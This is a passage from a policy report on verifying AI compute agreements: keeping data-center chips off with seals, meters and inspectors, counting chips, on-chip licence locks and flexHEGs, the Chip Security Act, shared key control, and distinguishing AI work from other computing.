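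Once the researchers allowed for meter error, this uncertainty came to 41 watts per chip. The least energy-intensive arithmetic in their tests used about half a trillionth of a joule per operation, so 41 watts could power up to 8 × 10¹³ operations a second, about a quarter of the chip's rated 16-bit speed. Useful work would run slower than this because it takes more energy than the test, which only multiplied zeros. A disconnected chip draws no power, which removes the uncertainty, so "off" should mean disconnected rather than idle.

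### Seven methods, from strongest to weakest

The table ranks the methods by how hard it would be to restart the site. The restart times are rough estimates based on how long similar work takes at a new site.

| Method | What it proves | Time to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Chips never delivered | The site has nothing to compute with | Up to five months, if chips are available |
| Chips removed to sealed storage | The same, as long as the store stays sealed | Weeks |
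| Power equipment removed | The racks have no working supply | Days for small parts, years for a new main transformer |
| Breakers locked open and sealed | Nobody has closed those circuits since the last check | Minutes to hours |
| Meters | No large current has passed through the metered cables | Minutes |
| Cameras | Nobody has touched the equipment in view | Minutes |
| Periodic visits | The site was off during the visit | Minutes |

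A building that has never received chips is the safest case, and also the cheapest for the owner. To start up the 100 MW site described in the first section, the operator would have to truck in and install about 490 racks. But the chips might be somewhere else, so this method depends on tracking them.

If the chips have already arrived, the operator can move them to a sealed store, as Iran did with most of its centrifuges. Each rack takes up about a square metre of floor, so all 490 would fit in a modest warehouse. The store should be some distance from the data center, so that an operator who broke the seals would still need a convoy of trucks to bring the chips back. Moving the chips carries some risk, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the fewer chips a violation requires, the easier it is to acquire them during transport. The owner might prefer to send the chips to another monitored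 site that has permission to run, where they could earn money.

Removing power equipment leaves the chips in place. Removing the main transformer would stop large-scale use of grid power for years, but on-site generators could still supply power. It may be more practical to remove the parts that connect each rack to its power supply, count them, and store them in a sealed room. However, these are ordinary electrical parts, and an operator could replace them far more easily than AI chips.

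Removing the network cables between racks leaves the racks powered on, and the chips inside each one can still work together. The MIRI draft lists a single 72-chip Nvidia rack as an example of a cluster that needs monitoring, because it far exceeds the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Disconnecting the network is therefore useful in addition to cutting the power, but can't replace it.

Electricians already lock breakers open so that nobody can turn on a circuit while they work on it. Inspectors would add their own seals. If they sealed every rack, the 100 MW site would need about 490 seals. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to the MIRI draft, so about 47 such data centers would need as many as the agency uses worldwide. Sealing only the main breakers for each hall would take far fewer, but someone who broke a single seal could then switch thousands of chips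 back on.

Meters, cameras and visits can reveal a restart but don't slow it down. They work best together, because a meter can miss a rewired circuit that a camera would catch, and a camera can't show whether current is flowing. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* also requires guards, access control and inspections at monitored sites, and doesn't rely on seals alone to protect against tampering.

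### How many inspectors a site would need

A visit every month or so may be enough for a building without chips, but a fully equipped site needs constant monitoring, even if its breakers are locked. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. That is too slow for an equipped 100 MW site, which could exceed the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in four hours.

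A data center that must stay switched off would probably need resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two at each American nuclear power plant. Inspectors at the IAEA and the equivalent body for chemical weapons earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to AMC Insights (2026). Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes about ten staff, so salaries would total roughly $0.8 to $1.3 million a year. That is about a thousandth of what it would cost the owner to leave the chips idle for a year.

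AMC Insights identifies recruiting inspectors as a concern, since senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This should be less of a problem for sites that are switched off, because electricians and auditors can check breakers, seals and serial numbers, and a few AI specialists could visit many sites in turn.

Resident inspectors could also work alongside data center staff, question them and examine the hardware by hand, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes. The article argues that this would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. Hiding one should be even harder at a site where nothing is supposed to run, because the technicians would know that any running rack was a violation, although how much they would tell inspectors probably depends on the country.

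### Counting chips from the factory to the hall

Inspectors can confirm that every chip is off only if they know how many there are. Under the MIRI draft, they would count new chips by following them, and the special memory that goes into them, from fabrication through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking new chips is comparatively easy because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced ones.

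Each country would also keep a register of the type, number, location and network connections of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. The register would also need to include each chip's memory, because the MIRI draft now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defined the 16-chip limit by speed alone.

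At the data center, inspectors would compare the register with what they find. The 100 MW site would hold about 35,000 chips if each had the computing capacity of 2.5 H100s, which is roughly that of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Counting the racks might take an afternoon, but it wouldn't reveal racks with some of their chips missing. To find those, inspectors could open a random sample, sized with the IAEA's formula from the section on nuclear plants. The table shows how many chips they would need to check for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

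| Chips missing, out of 35,000 | Equivalent in H100s | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1,750 | 115 |
| 72 (one rack's worth) | 180 | 1,100 |
| 7 | 17.5 | 9,800 |

A quick sample would reveal a large theft, but to find a shortage just above the 16-chip limit, inspectors would have to check more than a quarter of the site. They might as well check every chip once, on arrival, and then make sure nothing leaves.

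Swapped chips are harder to rule out than missing ones, because an operator could put a label with the right number on the wrong chip. Scher and Thiergart say that a determined government could defeat basic serial numbers. They suggest identifying each chip by a secret key stored inside it, or by tiny physical differences that nobody can copy, and estimate that this would take one to three years to put in place. Many chips already have some version of these identifiers, but nobody knows how well they would resist attack.

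Such a check generally requires the chip to be on, but the site has to stay off. Inspectors could therefore do it at delivery, before they seal the racks. After that, they would rely on the seals and an unbroken record of where each chip has been. If either failed, they would have to power up the affected racks and check the chips again.

Inspectors would also need to control the gates. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the exits of certain former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and sometimes x-ray it. At a data center, inspectors would check what enters as well as what leaves. Scher and Thiergart estimate that jointly monitored gates would take less than two years to set up and a chip register less than one. They call these estimates very optimistic, and assume governments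 would be as determined as the United States was after the September 11 attacks.

These checks cover only declared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a site contains every chip on its register while its owner keeps undeclared chips elsewhere.

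### What an electricity meter can show

Electricity meters are the simplest instrument for checking whether chips are off. They don't depend on the operator's software, and inspectors can add them to existing buildings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) suggests clamping a meter around an input cable and securing it against tampering. How much inspectors can learn from a meter depends greatly on where it is installed.

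Take a meter on the main supply of the 100 MW site, with an error of 1 percent. According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which is 1.3 kilowatts each including the rest of the server. Suppose a little extra cooling brings this to 1.4 kilowatts. Then:

- A 1 percent error on 100 MW is 1 MW, enough for about 700 H100s.
- Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, 700 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three weeks.
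- Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites, draw only about 22 kilowatts. To notice them, the meter would have to be accurate to about 0.02 percent.

A more accurate meter helps, but even good billing meters have an error of about 0.2 percent, which could still hide 140 running chips. With newer, more efficient chips, the same error could hide more computation.

This calculation applies to a site at full power. A meter's error is mostly a percentage of the electricity that flows through it, so the error shrinks when the site is off. The bigger problem is then the electricity that lights, pumps and ventilation legitimately use. The second row of the table assumes that this load is 500 kilowatts and varies unpredictably by 10 percent.

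| What the meter covers | Expected load | Uncertainty | H100s it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site at full power | 100 MW | 1 MW | 700 |
| Whole site with its chips off | 500 kW | 50 kW | 35 |
| One running rack | 120 kW | 1.2 kW | Fewer than 1 |
| Rack circuits in a disconnected hall | 0 | Close to 0 | 0 |

The arrangement in the last row is by far the best for inspectors, because any steady current is evidence of a violation. It requires the operator to put lights and pumps on a separate circuit from the racks. Inspectors may also need a smaller meter for the quiet period, since a meter sized for 100 MW measures a few hundred kilowatts poorly.

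*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests metering the unit that distributes power to each server, though coarser or finer measurements could also work. A few standard meters can cover a whole data center, while precise readings for each chip may require changes to the servers' design. A site with 56,000 actual H100s, at eight to a server, would need 7,000 server meters. With 72-chip racks, 490 rack meters would be enough. Even if each rack meter cost $5,000 to install and seal, which is a guess, the total would be about $2.5 million, compared with $1.85 billion for the chips, servers and networks.

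A meter measures only the cable it is attached to, so Baker and colleagues would have inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and compare the readings with the site's cooling equipment and heat. Batteries are another reason to measure close to the racks, because a battery can charge slowly and then supply a lot of power for a short time. To protect the operator's secrets, inspectors could read the meters' logs on site under the owner's supervision. The owner could also take apart a random sample of the meters to check that they record nothing else.

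Inspectors could also use the chip count to predict how much power a site should draw, then check whether it draws more. Scher and Thiergart warn that this is difficult where old chips run beside new ones, or AI chips beside ordinary computers. The MIRI draft asks countries to avoid keeping AI chips with unrelated equipment.

A whole-site meter is enough for a building without chips. At a fully disconnected site, it would reveal whether more than a few dozen chips were running. It can also show that a running site hasn't greatly exceeded its limit. Inspectors need a meter on every rack allowed to run, and on any inactive rack that shares a circuit with an active one.

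### Tests, maintenance and spare racks

Before a site opens, engineers have to run every rack to find faults. A single rack of 72 Blackwell chips, running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, does about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in a day, slightly more than the MIRI draft allows for training without approval.

Engineers could instead test one rack at a time, for an hour each, with its cables to the other racks unplugged. This would take about 20 days for the whole site, and each rack would do only about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. But it wouldn't test the network between racks, so the operator would still need to run them together at some point. The best time for that is just before activation, with inspectors present, so that a successful test leads straight to approved work.

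Maintenance is easier to separate from computing because it does not require power at the racks. A closed hall needs lighting, fire detection and ventilation, and its pumps may have to run occasionally to keep the coolant in good condition.

The difficult request would be to switch the chips on occasionally to check that they still work, as North Korea did with the machines at its reprocessing plant. A verifier could refuse and accept that some chips will be faulty when the site opens. Or it could treat each run as a test in which inspectors unseal a few racks, watch the run and reseal them.

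Large sites also keep spare equipment because chips fail. One spare rack is enough to exceed the 16-chip limit, so spare racks should be on the register and in a sealed room without a suitable power supply. Under the MIRI draft, broken and surplus chips count as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed, and nobody may salvage parts from them without permission. Otherwise an operator could report working chips as broken and keep them.

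The draft's 14-day notice period would be too slow for routine repairs if it applied to every move within a site. An approval could let the operator swap a failed chip for a registered spare immediately, as long as the failed chip goes into the sealed room the same day. Inspectors would check that each swap leaves the combined number of spares and failed chips unchanged.

### Sites approved for half their capacity

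Suppose the 100 MW site has four equal halls, and the operator may run two of them. Capping the whole site at 50 MW would be the simplest rule but easy to evade, because data centers usually draw less than their full capacity. If the two approved halls drew 35 MW, the operator could use another 15 MW in the closed halls, enough for more than 10,000 H100s, without exceeding the cap.

Better knowledge of the approved work doesn't fully solve this. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computing a power meter could miss on a chip that was also doing declared work. In their tests on the A100, the same number of 16-bit operations could use twice as much energy with some data as with other data. An inspector who sees only total energy use has to accept that the higher figure could be honest.

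In the worst case, declared work took up 42 percent of the chip's capacity, and the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of that capacity. The total can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work might use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. The 116 percent figure is again an upper limit, and when the researchers tried to hide work, they reached 41 percent. With much tighter restrictions, including the ability to repeat the declared work and compare its power use, the limit fell to about 6 percent. These results come from single chips in a laboratory, not a whole data center, but they suggest that total power is a poor guide to hidden work once some work is allowed.

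The closed halls should therefore have their own power supply, with the breakers locked open and a meter that should read zero. Inspectors would also remove the network cables between open and closed halls, and check that nobody had run a power cable from one to the other. If the chips were still installed, a single restarted hall could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 hours. Inspectors would need to react quickly, so the hall's seals and meters should raise an alarm immediately, without anyone having to read them.

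In the approved halls, inspectors would have to keep counting and identifying chips as well as measuring power, because a power limit alone wouldn't stop the operator from installing better chips. The approval should also forbid taking chips from a closed hall to repair an open one, since every exchange would require breaking a seal.

This kind of separation is much easier to design into a building than to add later. A construction approval could require a separate supply for each hall, breakers that inspectors can lock, space for meters beside the racks and a single gate for deliveries. In an older building where the same circuits feed open and closed areas, the operator would have to rewire the halls, put a sealed meter on every rack or remove the chips it isn't allowed to use.

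## Can chips be made unable to run without a permit?

If an operator breaks the seals on a closed hall and restores the power, the chips will work as before. A lock inside each chip could prevent this. The main proposal is the offline licence, a signed digital permit that lets a chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. When the permit runs out, the chip stops even if it still has power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of the field, found that nobody had yet manufactured two of the leading designs or tested them against physical attack.

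### How an offline licence works

The scheme uses a pair of keys, which are long numbers. The authority that grants permits signs licences with a private key, which it keeps secret. Each chip stores the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version of this scheme.

1. The authority writes a message that states how much work a chip may do, and signs it.
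2. The operator loads this licence into the chip's memory. The chip needs no internet connection, so staff could bring the file in on a memory stick.
3. When the chip starts, it checks that its built-in software (firmware) is genuine. It then looks for an unused licence and checks the signature.
4. The chip measures its work as it runs, for example by counting the ticks of its internal clock. It may compare several clocks in case someone has tampered with one.
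5. When the allowance is used up, the chip looks for another licence. If it finds none, it halts.

Each licence must work only once, or the operator could keep reloading the same file. The chip can enforce this by generating a random number that the next licence must include.

An expiring permit is more reliable than a remote "stop" command because the chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider expiry the only dependable kind of remote off-switch.

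A chip could also slow down instead of stopping, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests. Ansari describes a RAND design in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1 percent of its normal performance. That would be too much for a site that should be off, because the 100 MW site from the first section would still have the equivalent of 880 H100s, enough to reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 days.

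The length of a licence determines how quickly the authority can close a site. If the operator has just received three-month licences, the site can keep running for three months after the authority decides to close it. The 100 MW site could do 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, about one and a half times the compute used to train Grok 3. Daily licences would reduce this to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but a fault in the licensing office could then shut down every data center within a day. Storing spare licences on the chip would prevent such interruptions, but each spare would also delay a deliberate shutdown.

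### Blocking all use or only some uses

The simplest lock blocks all computation on a chip without a licence, so the chip doesn't have to identify what it is computing. This suits an approval that covers just one hall of a data center. The authority would issue licences only for the chips in that hall.

Such a lock can also cap total computing, but it can't distinguish training from other work. Suppose the 100 MW site were approved to answer questions but not to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. To guarantee this by counting FLOP alone, the authority would have to keep the whole site's allowance below 10²⁴ FLOP. Each of its 35,000 chips would get about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the site would have to stop answering questions after four hours.

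Another idea is to let chips exchange data quickly only within a small, approved group, which would make it hard to train a large model across many groups. Ansari rates on-chip limits of this kind as speculative. They may also become less useful, because startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

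A lock that blocks only certain uses therefore has to recognise the work and add up what thousands of chips contribute to it.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues propose enforcing permits with "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller computer called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor. Its design would be public so that rival governments could examine it.

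The guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to each result, stating how much computation went into it. If three chips worked on part of a model, the next processor would add up their receipts. At the end, the operator could prove that the training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or even the exact total. The processors could also enforce the limit by blocking any step that would take a run past it.

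The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from bypassing the guarantee processor. If sensors detected an intrusion, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign receipts. It could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. This mechanism is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

FlexHEGs could require an operating licence for all work or only some, such as large training runs. If a licence lapsed, the chip could be limited to a short list of uses that are always allowed, such as work on a small cluster or running a particular model that the authorities had signed as safe. Most chips used to answer questions might then never need a licence. But Petrie and colleagues warn that irrevocable permission is risky, because people may discover a model's dangers only after its release. Errors in the list would also be hard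 to fix.

The design could also help check sites that should be switched off. The guarantee processor could confirm that a chip had been idle. An authority might also be able to prove that it had issued no licence for a chip, so that another country would know, without inspecting the chip, that it couldn't run. Proving that no licence was issued is harder than proving that one exists, which only requires showing it.

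FlexHEGs can't determine what people do with the results. A program that finds security flaws looks the same whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. An operator could also train several models, each below the limit, and combine them into a larger system. Petrie and colleagues think this would produce less capable systems than a single large training run, and that limits could be set lower to account for it.

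They are confident that some version is feasible, but say strong physical security could take several years. An earlier, weaker version might use each server's network card as the guarantee processor and rely on locks, seals and cameras instead of a special enclosure.

### Which parts exist today

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms and rated how close each one is to use. The table shows those most relevant to activation.

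| Readiness | Mechanisms | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Available now | Site inspections, rough power monitoring, cloud companies' power to suspend customers | Nothing technical |
| Needs engineering | Chip registers, location checks by software, remote identity checks for cooperative users | Shared systems and software |
| Needs research | Secure counting of operations, flexHEGs, off-switches, licences that the chip enforces | Working prototypes, and new chips for the most secure versions |
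| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several parties sign, network limits built into chips | Most of the design |

Nvidia's H100 already has some of the parts needed for a licensing system. It has secret keys built in at the factory, accepts only signed firmware and has counters that track its operations. A firmware update might turn these into a basic licensing system without new hardware. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but the weakest against a determined attacker, because the counters were designed for finding faults and firmware can access them.

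James Petrie proposes a stronger design that would spread thousands of small locks across a new chip, each controlling a circuit that the chip needs. Each lock would use about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use 0.5 percent of the transistors on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once engineers add protection against attacks that measure or disturb the chip's power supply. But even if each lock needed four times as many transistors, 10,000 locks would use only 2 percent of the total.

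Time is a bigger problem than space. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years until enough of the new chips are in use. If work began in January 2027, that point would come between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari expects the few countries that control advanced chipmaking to lose much of their power to impose such a design between about 2032 and 2036. The dates are rough, and the readiness ratings are one researcher's judgment of published work, so they may miss secret projects that are further along.

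### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Governments are moving faster on a different technology, which checks where chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to a chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Delays make a chip seem farther away than it is, so in practice the method usually identifies only the country.

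A location check doesn't show what a chip is computing or whether it has permission to run. It also works poorly for a site that must stay off, because a disconnected chip can't reply. The server therefore can't distinguish a chip in a sealed hall from one that smugglers have unplugged and put on a ship.

A location check also acts as a permit if the chip cannot run until it has confirmed its location. Whoever runs the servers that check location could then disable the chip by not responding. To reduce this risk, Petrie and colleagues suggest hiding each chip's identity from the servers, or letting chips use servers run by several countries.

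The US Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, would not require such a lock. A House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November 2026 it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

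The final text was not yet public on 4 December, but Eastland's sources said that the bill had changed little. A version offered in June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), has these main provisions:

- Within a year, the Commerce Department must require a way to verify whether AI data center chips sent abroad have illegally gone to countries such as China.
- The method could be regular audits, declarations by a trusted company that controls the chips, location checks or something else that the department accepts.
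- The department can waive the rules if, among other conditions, they would place an undue burden on American competitiveness.
- The rules don't apply to chips in the United States. The bill also doesn't direct the department to require kill switches, or changes to hardware for location checks.

An exporter could therefore comply without changing its chips, and American sites such as Abilene and Colossus 2 would be exempt. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the audits needn't be random, so a smuggler might have time to prepare. The 2025 version also had a main deadline of 180 days, half the current one.

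A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November is closer to an activation approval. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), an overseas data center may need a new licence if it starts using its existing chips to supply a lot of computing power to a company based in China. The rule regulates a change of customer at a finished site, but nothing in the chips enforces it.

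Nvidia already has location software, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use the software. Fleet Intelligence estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). That is about 0.5 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, based on the Epoch AI estimate in the previous section.

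Nvidia promotes the software as a way to map GPUs, monitor their health and check that nobody has altered them, but not to switch them off. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't announced any penalty for companies that refuse to install it. Still, the requirement shows that chipmakers can introduce tracking quickly when they want to, even though an industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

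### Old chips, physical attacks and stolen keys

Chips already in use have no licence lock. A firmware update could add a weak one to some of them, but the owners would have to install it. If all the chips that Epoch AI expects Google to add at its Omaha site by 2028 had locks, locked chips would provide 78 percent of the site's computing. But the unlocked chips would still have more than twice the capacity of the 100 MW site, so inspectors would have to disconnect the old chips or monitor them by other means.

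Ansari expects companies to attack the locks mostly by looking for software flaws, and better-equipped criminals to try to disturb a chip's voltage while it checks a licence. A government that owns the chips could also open them in a laboratory and rewire their circuits with a beam of ions, but Ansari argues that nobody could do this to thousands of chips one at a time. The aim should therefore be to make tampering leave evidence that inspectors can find, as IAEA seals do, rather than to make it impossible.

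How well that argument works depends on the compute limit. At 40 percent of maximum speed, about 200 chips, each as powerful as 2.5 H100s, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. A national laboratory might manage to modify that many. Matching GPT-4's training run in the same time would take about 4,100 chips. Locks would therefore protect better against very large training runs than against small violations of a strict treaty. A flaw that works on every chip, or a backdoor added at the factory, would defeat the locks at any scale, so inspectors would need to watch production and take apart a random sample of finished chips.

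A thief who stole the private key could sign unlimited licences without touching a chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues identify forgery as a major risk and call for secure key management. Replacing a stolen key may be difficult, because in Petrie's off-switch design the matching public key is a permanent part of the chip, so the stolen key would work for as long as the chip did. If a firmware update could change the public key, the authority could recover from a theft. But anyone able to sign updates could then take over the whole system, so the authority would have to protect the ability to sign updates as carefully as the licence key.

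### Who should hold the keys?

Whoever controls the licences could let them expire and so shut down another country's data centers. A country that relied on AI for its hospitals, banks or army would be very reluctant to accept this. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could be backdoors, which Nvidia denies, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

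Americans have raised a similar objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that hackers could use a built-in security mechanism to disable chips in the United States. Part of its criticism concerned an earlier Senate bill that would have ordered a study of ways to alter how smuggled chips work. An offline licence avoids some of this danger because it needs no permanent connection for hackers to exploit, but a flaw in the lock could still stop the chips.

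Several governments could share control. Petrie and colleagues consider licences that need a signature from any one member of a group, from a majority or from every member. The chip could check several signatures, or engineers could split one private key into parts so that nobody ever holds the whole key. The table shows what each rule would mean for a group of five.

| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Keys a thief would need |
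|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

If a permit needed only one member's approval, the rule would barely restrain anyone, because each government could license its own chips. If it needed unanimous approval, every member could veto everyone else's data centers. A majority rule is a reasonable compromise, provided that no rival controls three of the five votes.

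A majority rule wouldn't work if the United States and China were the only members. Either each country could approve its own chips, or each could shut down the other's. Mutual vetoes might deter abuse, since a country that refused to renew its rival's licences would expect the same in return. But the threat would be unequal if one country depended more on AI or had more chips without locks. The two countries could add neutral members, but would have to agree on which ones.

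I think it would be better to limit what a country can block by refusing to sign a licence. Ordinary cloud services and approved AI models could run without one, while large training runs would need signatures from both countries. A dispute would then delay new models but wouldn't cut off the cloud services that hospitals rely on. However, this needs a lock that can distinguish between kinds of work, which is much harder to build than one that stops everything.

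Petrie and colleagues also describe a voluntary version. An owner would set its chips to follow certain rules for a fixed period, say a year, and could not undo this early. Other countries could verify the commitment without gaining any power over the chips. If owners had to renew their commitments well before they expired, everyone else would know from a missed renewal that the limits were about to end.

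Nobody has built a prototype of shared control over training runs. Ansari lists basic questions that designers still have to answer, such as who chooses the signatories and what happens if one of them doesn't respond. A single country could start with something simpler, because its government can already order a data center to close. For example, it could split the key between a regulator and a court so that neither could approve a site alone. It could also give operators enough spare licenses to keep running while they appeal a refusal to renew.

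## How can AI work be told apart from other computing?

A lock that stops every chip in a hall works without anyone knowing what the chips compute. But a government may want a site to keep running for another purpose, such as weather forecasting, web hosting or bitcoin mining, while making sure it does no AI work. How hard that is to check depends mostly on the equipment, because some chips can't run an AI model at all, while others can switch from a climate simulation to AI training in minutes.

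### What can change purpose

Bitcoin mining is the easiest kind of computing to tell apart from AI work, because its machines use chips that repeat a single calculation and can't do anything else. A mine can't train an AI model until the owner replaces every machine, though the rest of the site is easier to adapt.

Core Scientific, which is leasing two Texas sites to AMD, opened a bitcoin mine in Denton, Texas, in 2022. In June 2024 it agreed to convert several of its mines to hold Nvidia chips for the cloud company CoreWeave, and it later planned about 260 MW of computing at Denton. It could keep the land and the grid connection, but it had to remove the mining machines and add better cooling and backup power. Mining machines can be cooled with fans and outside air, and they can stop when the power fails. Core Scientific expected to start the conversions in late 2024 and have the first sites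 running in the first half of 2025, but bad weather and design changes delayed parts of the Denton project.

Converting a cryptocurrency mine into an AI data center takes months of visible construction, which a verifier could notice. But the owner avoids the long wait for a grid connection because the mine already has one. A government that lets a 260 MW mine connect to the grid has approved much of what an AI site of that size would need, so the approval should lapse if the owner changes the equipment.

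Some mines can switch much faster. Until 2022, people mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum with GPUs, which can also run AI models. CoreWeave began as an Ethereum miner and later rented out GPUs for other work.

| Equipment | Could it do AI work? | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining chips | No | – |
| Ordinary server processors | Yes, but slowly | Minutes |
| GPUs used for graphics or Ethereum mining | Yes, mostly with smaller models | Minutes to days |
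| GPUs in a scientific supercomputer | Yes | Minutes |
| Building and grid connection | Yes, with new chips and cooling | Months |

### Looking for AI chips

The simplest test is which chips a site has. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments could define certain chips as AI chips, as American export controls do, and stop monitoring sites that have none. This should work well for bitcoin mines and web hosts that use ordinary processors. Excluding sites with only a few thousand AI chips would be riskier, because several of them could train a model together.

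A modern scientific supercomputer would usually fail this test. El Capitan, which a US government laboratory uses to simulate nuclear weapons, has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, they could do 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and would exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10²⁴ FLOP, in eight hours.

Even a supercomputer without GPUs can train a fairly large model. Japan's Fugaku has about 159,000 general-purpose processors. In 2024 Japanese researchers used fewer than a tenth of them to train a language model with 13 billion parameters on 380 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so this run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, three times the level at which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*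 would require monitoring. An inventory should therefore add up the speed of all the processors at a site, as well as look for particular chip models.

The operator of a mixed site could make the inventory more useful by using AI chips only for AI. Baker and colleagues suggest running other work on ordinary processors where possible. A cloud company could host websites in one hall and keep its GPUs in another, and inspectors would then treat everything in the GPU hall as AI work. This wouldn't help with simulations that need GPUs to finish in a reasonable time.

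### Limiting numerical precision

A verifier could instead let a supercomputer keep its GPUs but make them worse at AI. One way is to restrict which number formats they can use. AI models work well with low-precision numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many simulations use 64 bits because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Koopmanschap and Barten include limits on precision and speed in their list of hardware controls, but only two of the eight proposals they compare mention such limits.

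The table shows the maximum speed of an Nvidia A100 in several formats, as Kimpson and colleagues list them.

| Number format | Trillion operations per second | Share of the 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 624 | 100% |
| 16-bit | 312 | 50% |
| TF32, a shortened 32-bit format | 156 | 25% |
| Full 32-bit | 19.5 | 3% |

Suppose a lock blocked everything except full 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. AI work that could have used 8-bit numbers would run 32 times slower, while conventional 64-bit simulations would run as before. That would be a serious obstacle for someone with a few hundred chips. But with the same slowdown, the 100 MW site from the first section would still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days instead of four hours, and could match GPT-4's training run in 16 weeks.

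A lock that blocks 8-bit arithmetic could also stop some of the scientific simulations it was meant to allow. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) discusses software that imitates 64-bit arithmetic by combining many 8-bit operations. Major scientific computing programs have begun to consider this method because it lets them use AI chips that lack 64-bit circuits.

Emulation also complicates any limit set in FLOP. Emulating one 64-bit operation may take dozens of 8-bit operations, so a rule has to specify which ones count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier) warns that technical ambiguities in compute accounting create loopholes, and proposes seven principles for avoiding them.

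In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose restricting a chip's memory instead. They simulated an A100 chip and cut its shared cache, a small, fast store for frequently used data, to an eighth of its normal size. The simulated chip processed users' prompts up to 80 percent more slowly but wrote answers about as fast as before. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the writing of answers.

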